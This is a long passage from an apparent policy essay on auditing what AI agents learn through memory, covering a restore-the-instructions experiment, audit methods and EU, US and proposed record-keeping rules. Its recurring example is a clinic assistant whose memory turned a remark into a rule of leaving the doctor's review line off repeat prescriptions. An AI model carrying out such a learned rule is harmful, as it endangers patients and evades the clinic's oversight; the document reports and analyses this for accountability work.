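|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Built up under the edited instructions | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Built up under the edited instructions | 5.4 |

Restoring the file removed only about a third of the change. The share that remained was (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

This was a small experiment with one model, and the memories themselves favoured quick answers. Tallam followed it with a pilot of 240 replies from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 50 stored questions and answers on unrelated technical subjects. The pilot measured how far each reply's meaning had shifted from that of the reply given under the original instructions with no memory. After Tallam restored the original instructions, an average of 78% of the shift remained for the GPT model and 80% for Claude.

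The pilot can't show that the memory preserved the effect of the edited instructions, because adding any 50 items to the input might have changed the replies just as much. Tallam acknowledges this. The pilot also didn't compare two runs of the original setup, so it doesn't measure how much replies vary when the setup stays the same.

Restoring an agent's instruction file may not restore its behaviour while its memory stays in place, but the size of the memory's remaining effect is uncertain. An auditor should test the restored file with the current memory, with an empty one and with a neutral one of the same length. If the current memory gives different results from the neutral one, its content is still affecting behaviour. Anyone can run the SOUL.md that the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun published, but without the lost memory files they would be testing a different agent.

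### When the model or the edit history is gone

If the provider has retired the model, the auditor can run the copy on the model's successor, but Leong's results show how much neighbouring versions can differ. The auditor should first give the successor some logged inputs and check whether it omits the review line about as often as the original did. If it does, testing the successor with and without the memory gives reasonable evidence about the original. If it doesn't, the test provides little evidence about the original, and a clean result doesn't rule out a problem in the old system.

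A retired embedding model causes a similar problem. Tallam notes that OpenAI offers no dated version of the embedding model used in the pilot, and so archived the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model had produced. An auditor who has the clinic's embeddings can reuse them for the stored facts but still needs the same model to convert new test messages.

Without the edit history, the auditor can test only the current store and any older snapshots that survive. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that anyone who deletes old records either keep the hashes needed to check the rest or accept a date before which nobody can verify the set.

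If the original conversations survive, the auditor can run them through the memory software again, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did to build their checkpoints. The software may write different notes each time, so the auditor should do this repeatedly. If nine of ten runs turn the receptionist's remark into a general rule, the software probably did the same in spring. The runs wouldn't show when the clinic's rule appeared or whether somebody edited it later.

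| What is gone | What the auditor can still establish | What the auditor can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether logged inputs contained the rule; how a successor responds to it | How often the original model would have left out the line in new cases |
| The edit history | How the current store changes replies; that the rule existed on any date when it appears in a log | When the rule first appeared, who changed it and what it said before |
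| Both | What the surviving logs contain; how the current store affects a successor | How the original system would have behaved with an earlier memory |

Even when both are gone, the auditor can use old logs, without running a model, to compare replies to repeat prescription requests with and without the rule in the input. If the review line is missing from 45 of 50 replies with the rule and 2 of 50 without it, the rule is the most likely cause. The auditor would still need to check that the two groups came from the same period and involved similar requests, since a change of model or instructions between them could produce the same pattern.

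## What current law already requires of these holders

If the history of the clinic's memory store is missing, it is most likely because nobody was required to keep it. No EU law now in force specifically requires the clinic, its memory service or its model developer to record what the assistant has learned. The EU AI Act will require some logs from December 2027, but only for high-risk AI systems, a class that probably excludes the clinic's assistant. Data protection law lets patients see the data held about them, and a court can order disclosure of whatever still exists.

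The table shows the legal position in December 2026 for a clinic in the EU. Besides the people in the last column, courts can demand relevant records in a lawsuit, and data protection regulators can demand them from any organisation that handles patients' data.

| Holder | Must it keep records of what the assistant learned? | For how long? | Who else may demand them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Only what belongs in a patient's medical record; from December 2027 also logs, if the assistant is high-risk | Medical records: as national law requires; logs: at least six months | Patients, for data about themselves |
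| The memory service | No, unless the clinic instructs it to | Until the clinic orders deletion or the contract ends | The clinic |
| The inference provider | No | Its own policy, often 30 days | The clinic, as far as the contract allows |
| OpenClaw's maintainers | No | Not applicable | Nobody, because they hold none of the clinic's data |
| The contractor who fine-tuned the open model | No, unless the contract requires it | As the contract provides | The clinic |
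| The maker of the doctor's phone | No | Mostly the doctor's settings | The doctor, for data the company can link to the doctor |
| A person running an agent for private purposes | No | The person's choice | Nobody |

### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, contains the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The word has a different meaning in "inference provider". A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

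The clinic is a deployer. It may also be the provider, because it assembled the assistant itself, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. If the clinic had bought a finished assistant, the seller would be the provider.

The memory service is a component supplier, a company whose tools or services go into someone else's system. It may also be the provider of a separate AI system, because it uses a language model to extract facts, but that doesn't make it the provider of the clinic's assistant.

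The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of agent. A customer-service agent that answers questions and changes orders mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, while a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses is a medical device and must also meet the full high-risk requirements.

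The clinic's assistant drafts replies and keeps the appointment book, so it is closer to the customer-service agent. That would change if the clinic used it to suggest diagnoses. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider can't keep a system out of the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its examples or marketing promote them. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft guidelines cover linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. Splitting the work between two agents would therefore not avoid the rules.

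#### Dates after the 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including those on logs and component suppliers. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Papers from before July often give the old date of 2 August 2026.

For systems already in service on those dates, the rules apply only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. New memories change how an assistant behaves but probably don't count as a design change, so a private clinic that set up its assistant in 2026 might never have to keep these logs, even if the assistant were high-risk.

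### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. A clinic that bought an office assistant and used it for diagnosis would meet the third condition. These rules apply to whole systems, unlike the one-third compute guideline, which applies to models.

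A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Nobody has settled whether accumulated memory can count as one. Nannini and colleagues argue that retrieving stored items doesn't count if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. Retraining the weights on users' data might count. They consider the hardest cases to be agents whose behaviour drifts in unplanned ways, for instance because memory builds up over many sessions.

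The EU's usual test for software changes assumes a distinct update, but a memory store can change a little every day. It can also be hard to tell who changed it. At the clinic, the rule about the review line appeared without anyone deciding to modify the assistant. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report by the think tank CERRE, noted that the Commission was still writing guidelines on substantial modification.

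When a new party becomes the provider, the original provider must cooperate with it. Under the 2026 amendments, this can include sharing technical documentation and known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The original provider owes this duty to the new provider, so an auditor would have to get the material from the new provider.

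#### The written agreement with component suppliers

Article 25(4) is the part of the Act most likely to help with a memory service. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. If the clinic's assistant were high-risk, the clinic could use this agreement to obtain the store's edit history and access logs.

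Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* why a provider would need this. Companies in an AI supply chain often don't share what they know about risks, and some risks arise only when their products work together. The clinic's fault arose from this kind of interaction, because the model followed the rule it received and the memory service stored what looked like a preference.

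However, the Act doesn't set a retention period for the supplier. The requirement also doesn't apply to tools that their makers publish under a free and open-source licence, so OpenClaw's maintainers wouldn't have to sign anything.

The amendments also added a fine for breaking these rules, but it may not apply to every supplier. It covers "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator includes providers, deployers, importers and several others, but not component suppliers as such. A memory service might still be fined as the provider of its own AI system.

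### Whether "logs" include memories

The European Commission's *Article 12* describes logs as the automatic recording of events over a high-risk system's lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these events must help with identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring by the deployer.

Creating, changing or retrieving a memory is an event, and the rule about the review line shows that one such event can put patients at risk. The better reading is therefore that a high-risk system with memory should log changes to that memory. A copy of the clinic's store is probably not a log, because a stored memory is not an event.

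The Act is less clear about how much detail the log needs. *Record-keeping*, appliedAI Institute's technical guide to the Act, points out that the Act doesn't specify which data to record. An entry such as "record 418 changed at 10:42" might satisfy a regulator, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it. If each entry included the old and new text, the auditor could reconstruct the store as it stood on any date.

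Nannini and colleagues go further and recommend saving versions of an agent's memory, tools and rules at set intervals. Without these, they argue, a provider can't distinguish ordinary variation between replies from a lasting change in behaviour, and so can't show that a high-risk agent still meets the Act's requirements. That is a reasonable inference from several provisions taken together, but the Act doesn't mention saving versions.

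#### Who has to keep the logs

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. If the receptionist gave the instruction on 10 April, the clinic could delete the log entry on 10 October, before an audit that began in December could examine it.

Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs under their control. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces this rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives it for deployers. If the clinic can't access the memory service's records of changes, it has no duty to keep them. The service has no such duty either, because it is neither the assistant's provider nor its deployer. The written agreement under Article 25(4) could fill this gap if it covered those records.

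The amendments created one power that could preserve memory itself. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI companies directly, can order an operator (as the Act defines the term) to keep all data needed to check compliance. This power covers only the systems the office supervises, mainly those where one company makes both the model and the product built on it. If the receptionist had used Anthropic's own app, Anthropic could receive such an order. The clinic's assistant combines several companies' products, so the AI Office normally wouldn't supervise it.

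#### Personal use and open-source software

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, so they have no deployer duties. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a system for recording what agents do, argues that Article 12 assumes a central provider that controls the log. It suggests that on personal hardware the user is the provider, deployer and overseer at once. Article 12 does leave a gap there, but the Act doesn't count a purely private user as a deployer.

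The exemption depends on the activity, not on who owns the device. A doctor who uses a phone assistant to plan a holiday is exempt, but becomes a deployer when using it to draft replies to patients.

The Act also exempts most AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not apply if somebody puts the system on the market or into service as high-risk, or if the Act's bans or transparency rules cover it. A company that sold a diagnostic product built on OpenClaw would therefore have duties for that product.

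### Why a memory service refers auditors to its customer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines two other roles. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic is the controller for its patients' data, and the memory service is normally its processor. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the controller is responsible for what an agent does with personal data, because the agent isn't a legal person.

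A processor has to follow the controller's instructions, so a service that gave the clinic's memories to an auditor just because the auditor asked would break its contract. It could also become a controller for that disclosure, with no legal basis for it. The service will therefore refer the auditor to the clinic. It will usually refer patients there too, because the clinic, as controller, has to deal with their requests and the service only has to help.

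This changes if the service also uses the memories for its own purposes, such as improving its extraction software. It is then a controller for that use, and patients can send requests to it directly. The auditor should check the service's terms for such a purpose, which may also affect the service's position under the US Stored Communications Act.

Controller and processor roles are harder to assign when several agents and services exchange data, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the open practical questions. The auditor should ask the clinic for its contracts with each company, which should state who holds which role. A company's role depends more on what it does with the data than on the label in the contract.

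### What a patient's access request can return

Anyone can ask a controller for a copy of their personal data, along with the purposes of the processing, the recipients and the planned storage period. The controller normally has one month to reply, and can take two more months if the request is complex. An outside auditor has no such right, but a patient can either authorise the auditor to make the request or share the reply with the auditor.

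Through an access request, the patient whose prescription started the problem could obtain the clinic's reply and the parts of the receptionist's instruction that concern the patient. The response might omit the most important record, "The clinic leaves out the review line on repeat prescriptions", because it describes how the clinic works and identifies no patient, so it may not be anybody's personal data. If the store names the receptionist as the source, the receptionist has a better claim to see it. Access requests are therefore a good way to find out what a system holds about a person, but they may not reveal the rules it follows.

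*FORGETMENOT* (2026), which studies privacy in commercial agents, distinguishes visible memory from internal memory that may stay hidden from the user. The right of access covers personal data in both, so people should ask for more than the memories they can see in an app. But a company doesn't have to collect extra information just to identify whose data it has, so Apple wouldn't have to link its anonymous server records to the doctor's account.

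The right to data portability is narrower. It lets people receive data they provided in a format that other software can read. It applies only where the processing is automated and rests on their consent or a contract with them. Regulators count activity that a company observes as data the person provided, but not the conclusions the company draws. A user of a consumer chatbot could therefore probably obtain past messages this way, but not everything the software inferred from them. The clinic's patients may have no portability right, since clinics often rely on other legal grounds for handling patient data.

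### How long memories may last

The GDPR lets a controller keep identifiable personal data only for as long as the purpose requires, but sets no fixed period. That limit is hard to judge when the purpose is to be useful in some future conversation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats how the rule applies to agent memory as an open question, and *What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that the GDPR doesn't specify how a memory layer should decide what to keep.

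The rule generally favours deletion. A possible future audit of the assistant is a weak reason to keep patients' messages for years, but a specific dispute is much stronger. The right to have data erased doesn't apply where the controller needs the data for a legal claim. A patient with a claim can also ask the clinic to keep data it would otherwise delete.

When the contract ends, the service must delete the clinic's data or return it, whichever the clinic chooses, unless another law requires the service to keep it. A clinic that cancels as soon as it discovers the fault could therefore lose the whole store. It should export what data it can and ask for the rest before it cancels.

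#### The French note and the Irish statement

On 20 July 2026, France's data protection regulator, CNIL, and CIANum, an advisory council on AI and digital policy, published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. The note confirms that the GDPR applies in full to agents and that somebody must always be identifiable as the controller. It also describes the difficulty auditors face. When several agents each have their own memory, a person may not know which one collected a fact, where it went or whom to ask about it. Someone who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent can't easily check that it is also gone from the agent's memory.

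In the note, CNIL and CIANum suggest that users should be able to see which personal data, agents and outside services were involved in each task, and in what order, which would help auditors a great deal. They also suggest giving each agent a separate memory with a size limit and automatic expiry, which would protect privacy but delete old evidence. To serve both aims, a system could let memories expire but keep a protected record of changes for longer, though any personal data in that record would need its own storage limit.

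These are proposals and create no new duties. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's regulator took a similar position on memory in February, calling for strict retention periods, separation between users and between purposes, and memory designed so that people can have their data erased. The European Commission and the EU's data protection regulators are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, which CNIL and CIANum expected by the end of 2026.

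Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) concerns agents that can read people's email and direct messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data from those messages, and the regulator got them to commit not to. It also warned that people who write to someone with such an agent probably don't know the agent may read their messages.

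The statement covers training and doesn't require anyone to keep records or give auditors access. If the companies keep their commitments, what their agents learn from private messages should stay out of the models' weights, but it could still build up in memory stores, which the commitments don't cover.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may give injured people the strongest way to obtain a company's records. It lets them claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving negligence, and it explicitly covers software. National laws must apply it to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

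A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist at release. That defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a connected digital service that the manufacturer still controlled. A company that sold the clinic an assistant with built-in memory therefore couldn't escape liability just because the harmful rule appeared months later. A separate memory service could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

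The clinic's current assistant entered service early enough for the old rules to apply. The new rules might apply to it later because, under the directive's preamble, a product that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as entering service again when the change happens.

Suppose a patient takes a repeat prescription that no doctor has reviewed, becomes ill and sues the company that supplied the assistant. The disclosure rules work as follows:

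1. The patient gives the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The faulty reply and an auditor's test results might do this.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise.

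The company can also ask the court to make the patient disclose evidence, which could include the patient's own chat history.

These rules cover only claims for injury, property damage, or loss of data that the claimant didn't use professionally. Financial loss alone doesn't count. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent whose outdated investment advice costs a client money, but the client's claim would probably fail under the directive.

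The directive also doesn't require companies to keep evidence in case somebody sues. A patient has three years to bring a claim after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, but many inference providers delete their logs after 30 days. A company that deleted its records under an ordinary policy has nothing left to disclose. As soon as a claim seems possible, the patient's lawyer should ask every holder to preserve its records.

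### United States

The main US laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general models, don't cover the clinic or its memory service. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, though smaller developers must also publish some information about new models and report serious safety incidents. A developer that removes sensitive passages from a published safety document must keep the full version for five years. These documents describe the model and the developer's safety practices, not what a customer's assistant has learned.

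Fine-tuning someone else's frontier model doesn't make the clinic's contractor a frontier developer under SB 53, because the contractor itself would have to use as much computing power as the law's definition of a frontier model requires. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its duties on developers of frontier models. The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is only a bill, so it doesn't bind anyone yet.

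Under the US health-privacy law HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act), a memory service that stores patient information for a clinic is normally a "business associate" and must sign a contract with the clinic. The clinic and the service must both be able to record and examine activity in their systems that contain this information. The federal health department can demand the service's records to check compliance, and patients can ask the clinic for the records it uses to make decisions about them.

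HIPAA requires six years' retention of certain compliance documents, but this rule doesn't clearly cover every access log, and HIPAA doesn't require a history of changes to an assistant's memory. An auditor working for a US clinic should ask for the business associate contract first, because the clinic may have negotiated longer retention or a right to inspect the service's logs.

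## Whether a duty to keep and disclose records can be placed on intermediaries

A legislature could require intermediaries to record what AI systems learn and to disclose those records in defined cases. Such a duty could work well for companies that store AI memory for others. The law could also require makers of agent frameworks and phones to build in a recorder, even though they don't hold the data. The duty would be of little use against a person who runs an agent alone and wants to leave no trace.

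### Who has proposed what

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, mainly concerns agents that a company runs for its users, because the company can see the agent's inputs and outputs. It proposes activity logs, which could cover how an agent manages its memory and any updates to its weights. The logs might have to outlast the agent, since harm can appear late and a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory.

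Some users bypass such companies by running a downloaded agent themselves or combining parts from several companies, each of which supplies too little to justify being monitored. For these cases, Chan and colleagues suggest relying on two kinds of intermediary. Compute providers, which rent out the hardware, could notice large deployments and ask the customer to prove that it keeps logs. Providers of tools and services, such as banks, could refuse agents without an identifier. Neither measure would have caught the clinic's fault, because its assistant uses little computing power and could have carried a valid identifier.

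*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should have legal duties, including record keeping. One provider serves many AI companies, so a regulator has fewer firms to deal with. Providers already collect usage data for billing, and their records could link an incident to a real customer. Airlines, banks and phone companies already keep records for similar reasons.

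The proposal covers only customers working with frontier models, and only high-level information such as how much computing a job used. Its case study was a US executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its reasoning about the intermediary's position also applies to memory services, since one service stores memory for many operators and already has the data. Its reasoning about privacy does not apply, because a large company's computing totals reveal little about any individual, whereas an auditor needs the contents of a memory store.

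*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers and deployers by default keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it, and record what information each tool had available for personalization. They would keep the logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation needed more time. The initial period could be longer for agents that handle money or use people's accounts. A memory service would have no duty of its own under this proposal.

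The consensus from an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 lists auditability among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct an agent's actions and decisions, including how retrieved information influenced them. Agent developers would build the logging, and operators would configure and protect it. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them would keep their records consistent. The principle sets no retention period and gives memory services no separate role.

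Two engineering designs deal with memory directly, though neither would bind a memory service by itself. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) calls for contracts with memory providers and requirements for evidence, without prescribing a single storage technology. It also suggests recording which facts influenced which decisions, so that an operator who corrects a source can withdraw whatever depended on it. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) proposes memory software that supports retention, expiry, audit and deletion, with rules for who may create, approve or change each memory.

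*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes an economic case for regulation. Existing agent frameworks don't log enough for an investigator to reconstruct what happened. Operators would have to pay for better logs, but much of the harm from poor logs falls on other people, so the market supplies too little logging. The same applies to the clinic, which would have to pay for a history that mainly protects its patients.

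The clinic also can't fix this alone if the records are on another company's computers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that when agents from different organisations interact, controls move out of each organisation's reach. The report, written for the Australian government, identifies these gaps for policymakers but doesn't recommend a law to close them.

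### Brokers' records held by other companies

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep certain records. If another company prepares or maintains those records, it must file a signed undertaking with the SEC to let the agency examine them and to supply complete copies promptly.

The SEC explains in its Federal Register notice (2022) that the undertaking dates from 1977. Records had sometimes been unavailable when a broker or its service company was in financial trouble, and one concern was that a service company might refuse to hand over records because the broker hadn't paid. A contract that lets the company withhold or delete records for non-payment still conflicts with the rule. If the company deletes records too early, the broker has broken the rule, and the company may be liable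 for causing or assisting the violation.

The 2022 amendments added a lighter undertaking for cloud companies. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that the company acknowledges that the broker owns the records, and agrees to help with official access and not to block it. This undertaking is available only if the broker can reach the records without the company's help, including help with decryption.

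The amendments also let brokers keep an audit trail instead of storing records in an unalterable form. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it, so that someone can re-create the original record. An auditor needs almost the same thing from a memory service. Such a trail would have preserved the clinic's earlier rule even under Mem0's old method, which could overwrite facts.

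The undertaking would also help with a memory service that refers every question back to its customer, because the service would already have promised to answer the regulator. But brokers are licensed firms with a defined set of required records and a regular examiner. The clinic's assistant has no equivalent, so a law would first have to define which memories count as records. Rule 17a-4 also gives access to the SEC and its designees, not to private auditors.

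The financial industry wants to abolish the undertaking. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025), the trade association SIFMA told the SEC that the requirement discourages firms from adopting secure technology and that some cloud companies refuse to sign. It also asked the SEC to exclude all inputs to and outputs from AI tools from the communications that firms must keep. The SEC's agenda for October included two proposals on recordkeeping, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

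An AI memory service with few regulated customers could also refuse to sign and lose little business. A duty that applied directly to the service would remove that choice.

### Phone and internet records in the EU

A broad retention duty can fail in court, as the EU's did. A 2006 directive required phone and internet companies to keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The police could use the data to investigate serious crime. The companies did not have to keep what people said or wrote.

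In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive, which covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to any crime. The directive set no clear limits on who could see the data and didn't require a court or independent body to approve access first. It also didn't protect the data well enough against misuse and allowed companies to store it outside the EU.

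Governments tried to keep similar rules in national law, and the court drew the limits more precisely over the next decade:

- *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) barred general retention of this data for fighting crime, but allowed retention aimed at particular people or places.
- *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allowed temporary general retention during a serious threat to national security. It also allowed a "quick freeze", in which an authority orders a company to keep data it already has.
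- *SpaceNet* (2022) rejected a German law even though it required only four weeks' retention for location data and ten weeks for most other data.
- A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling (2024) allowed general retention of internet addresses to identify suspected offenders, including for lesser offences, if companies keep them strictly separate from data that would reveal details of private life.

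No EU-wide law has replaced the directive, and national rules differ. In 2025, the European Commission began preparing new legislation, which will have to comply with these rulings.

A memory store is more revealing than the records in these cases because it holds the substance of what people said. A law that made every memory service keep every user's memories for the police would therefore probably fail. An audit duty could be much narrower, with the customer controlling the records and a court approving each request for access.

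A quick freeze works well in this setting too, but it comes too late for some evidence. If the clinic's auditor obtained one in December, it would preserve the store as it stood then and any surviving history, but it couldn't restore a rule that the software had overwritten in spring. To keep that kind of evidence, intermediaries would have to record some information before anyone suspects a fault, and European courts examine such advance recording most strictly.

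### Event data recorders in cars

An event data recorder stores a car's speed, braking and similar measurements for a few seconds around a crash. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has needed one. The driver can't switch it off, and the data doesn't identify the owner. US law doesn't require manufacturers to fit a recorder, but if they do, it sets the minimum data the recorder must store. The manufacturer must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available.

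Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else can generally access it only with that person's consent, a court order or under another exception listed in the Act. The manufacturer therefore has a duty to make records possible without having to collect them from everyone.

The same division would suit OpenClaw and phone assistants. The maker would supply a recorder and a tool for reading the records, and the user would keep them. An auditor could then examine the doctor's phone with consent, without the phone's maker holding a readable copy.

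AI memory needs a longer record than a car's crash recorder keeps. A crash is sudden and sensors can detect it, whereas the clinic's assistant left out the review line for months before anyone noticed. A recorder that kept only the minutes before a complaint would capture the faulty reply but not the receptionist's instruction. The longer record would also be much more personal than a record of a car's speed.

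### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a US court dealt with a conflict between preserving evidence and keeping promises to delete data. OpenAI normally erases ChatGPT conversations within 30 days of users deleting them. The news organisations suing OpenAI argued that this could destroy evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

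The order applied to users of ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid plans, and to companies using OpenAI's API under standard terms. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or API customers with zero-retention agreements. People who had deleted a private conversation therefore had less protection than large organisations with better contracts, although neither group was a party to the case.

One user tried to intervene in the lawsuit, calling the order that OpenAI keep users' conversations a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Judge Wang rejected this, reasoning that a private company was keeping data for a limited purpose in a lawsuit. Keeping the conversations did not by itself let anyone outside OpenAI read them. But OpenAI was still holding conversations that users had expected it to delete, and these could be sought in later legal demands.

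OpenAI's continuing duty ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement that the court approved in October, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved. The dispute then moved to a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over the sample.

The case shows that a company can suspend deletion on a huge scale when a court requires it, so a promise to delete should mention that possibility. If OpenAI had been able to set aside a suitable sample at the start, the court might not have needed to order the preservation of so many strangers' conversations. An order for a complaint about one clinic can be far narrower, because the auditor knows which account matters.

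### Four ways to impose the duty

| Route | Who is reached | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Memory services, fine-tuning services and device makers that do business in the country | Foreign services with no business there; anonymous operators |
| Contract terms passed down by model developers | Operators and memory services that use the developer's models | Anyone using an open model or a developer with looser terms |
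| Procurement rules | Suppliers to public bodies and large buyers, and their subcontractors | Consumer apps; suppliers with only private customers; personal agents |
| Framework defaults | Everyone who keeps the standard settings, including hobbyists | Anyone who changes the settings, edits the code or deletes the records |

Only a statute can make a memory service answerable to a court or regulator regardless of what its customers have negotiated. But statutes are slow to pass and hard to correct, so a statute should specify what a record must show without prescribing the storage technology.

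Model developers could act sooner by selling access only to operators that keep a memory history and require the same of their memory services. Anthropic's planned arrangement, under which customers keep monitoring records in their own cloud accounts, is close to this. But a developer can't see whether a separate store keeps its history, and a developer that sets this condition may lose customers to a rival. The auditor isn't a party to the contract, so usually couldn't enforce the condition. The operator of MJ Rathbun switched between several providers, so each of them would have needed the same condition.

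Procurement rules suit health care well. A national health service could buy only assistants whose memory suppliers sign an undertaking like the one for brokers' records. It could also use existing security standards. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes one from OWASP, a software security organisation, that calls for audit logs of security-critical actions, including the approver, time, details and outcome of each. A clinic with two doctors has little bargaining power, but a supplier that builds such logs for a large buyer may offer them to all its customers.

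A framework's default settings apply even to people no regulator could find. OpenClaw's maintainers could change the defaults to keep runtime logs for longer than 24 hours and save a version history of SOUL.md. Most operators would probably leave these settings alone. The defaults wouldn't stop someone from deleting the whole machine, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

It would be sensible to combine a statute for companies that store memory with recorders built into frameworks and devices. The record format could be tested through procurement and contract terms before legislators write it into law. *Visibility into AI Agents* similarly recommends exploring voluntary standards first, and suggests business uses may deserve priority over personal ones.

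### A limited duty

The following draft puts most of the duty on companies that already hold the records.

This duty applies to companies that store AI memory or fine-tuned weights for others and either have at least 100,000 end users or market the service for health care, credit, recruitment or public services. It does not apply to private individuals or to cloud companies that only rent out storage. For each change to a memory, the company records the old text, the new text, the passage that led to the change, the time, and the person or program responsible. It also records changes to its extraction software, embedding model and search settings, and keeps each version of fine-tuned weights with the name of the base model and a list of the training files. It keeps each record for 12 months and then deletes it. If a private user deletes a memory, or a person exercises a legal right to erasure,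 the company destroys the text within 30 days, including the copy in the history, and keeps only the time and a digest (hash) of the text. A preservation order suspends this erasure for the records it names. The company gives the records to its customer, or to an auditor the customer appoints, within 14 days of a request. Anyone else needs a court order that names the account, the period and the suspected harm. In an emergency, a regulator may freeze named records for 90 days but needs a court's permission to read them. The company encrypts the history with a key that the customer controls, logs all access, and may not use the history for training or advertising. It tells the customer about every request unless a court forbids this, and publishes the number of requests each year. Companies that sell agent frameworks or devices with built-in assistants supply a recorder, switched on by default,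 and a tool for exporting its contents, but they do not have to collect the records.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for some logs would be too short for the clinic's case, so the draft requires 12 months. Some harms would still take longer than that to appear, but a longer period would mean keeping more private text.

Clause 2 includes the part of the conversation that led to each change because a memory can misstate what the user meant, as the clinic's rule does. The draft leaves out the rest of the conversation, so an auditor would sometimes miss useful context, but the service would store much less about patients.

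For clause 6, the service could encrypt each entry with the customer's public key when writing it. Only the customer's private key could decrypt the entry, so the service couldn't read its own archive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar split for agents. A routine record contains the time, the rule applied and a digest, while an optional encrypted recording holds the content and can be decrypted only on agreed terms. The digest can be used to check that a recording produced later is the original.

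If the clinic refused to use its key, the court would have to order it to. If the clinic had lost the key, no one could recover the text, though the remaining details could still show when a memory changed and which program changed it. A customer that must keep records should therefore give a spare key to its lawyer or another trusted party.

#### What it would cost

Suppose a user's memory changes 200 times a day and each entry takes up 500 bytes. That is 100,000 bytes a day, or

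200 × 500 × 365 = 36.5 million bytes

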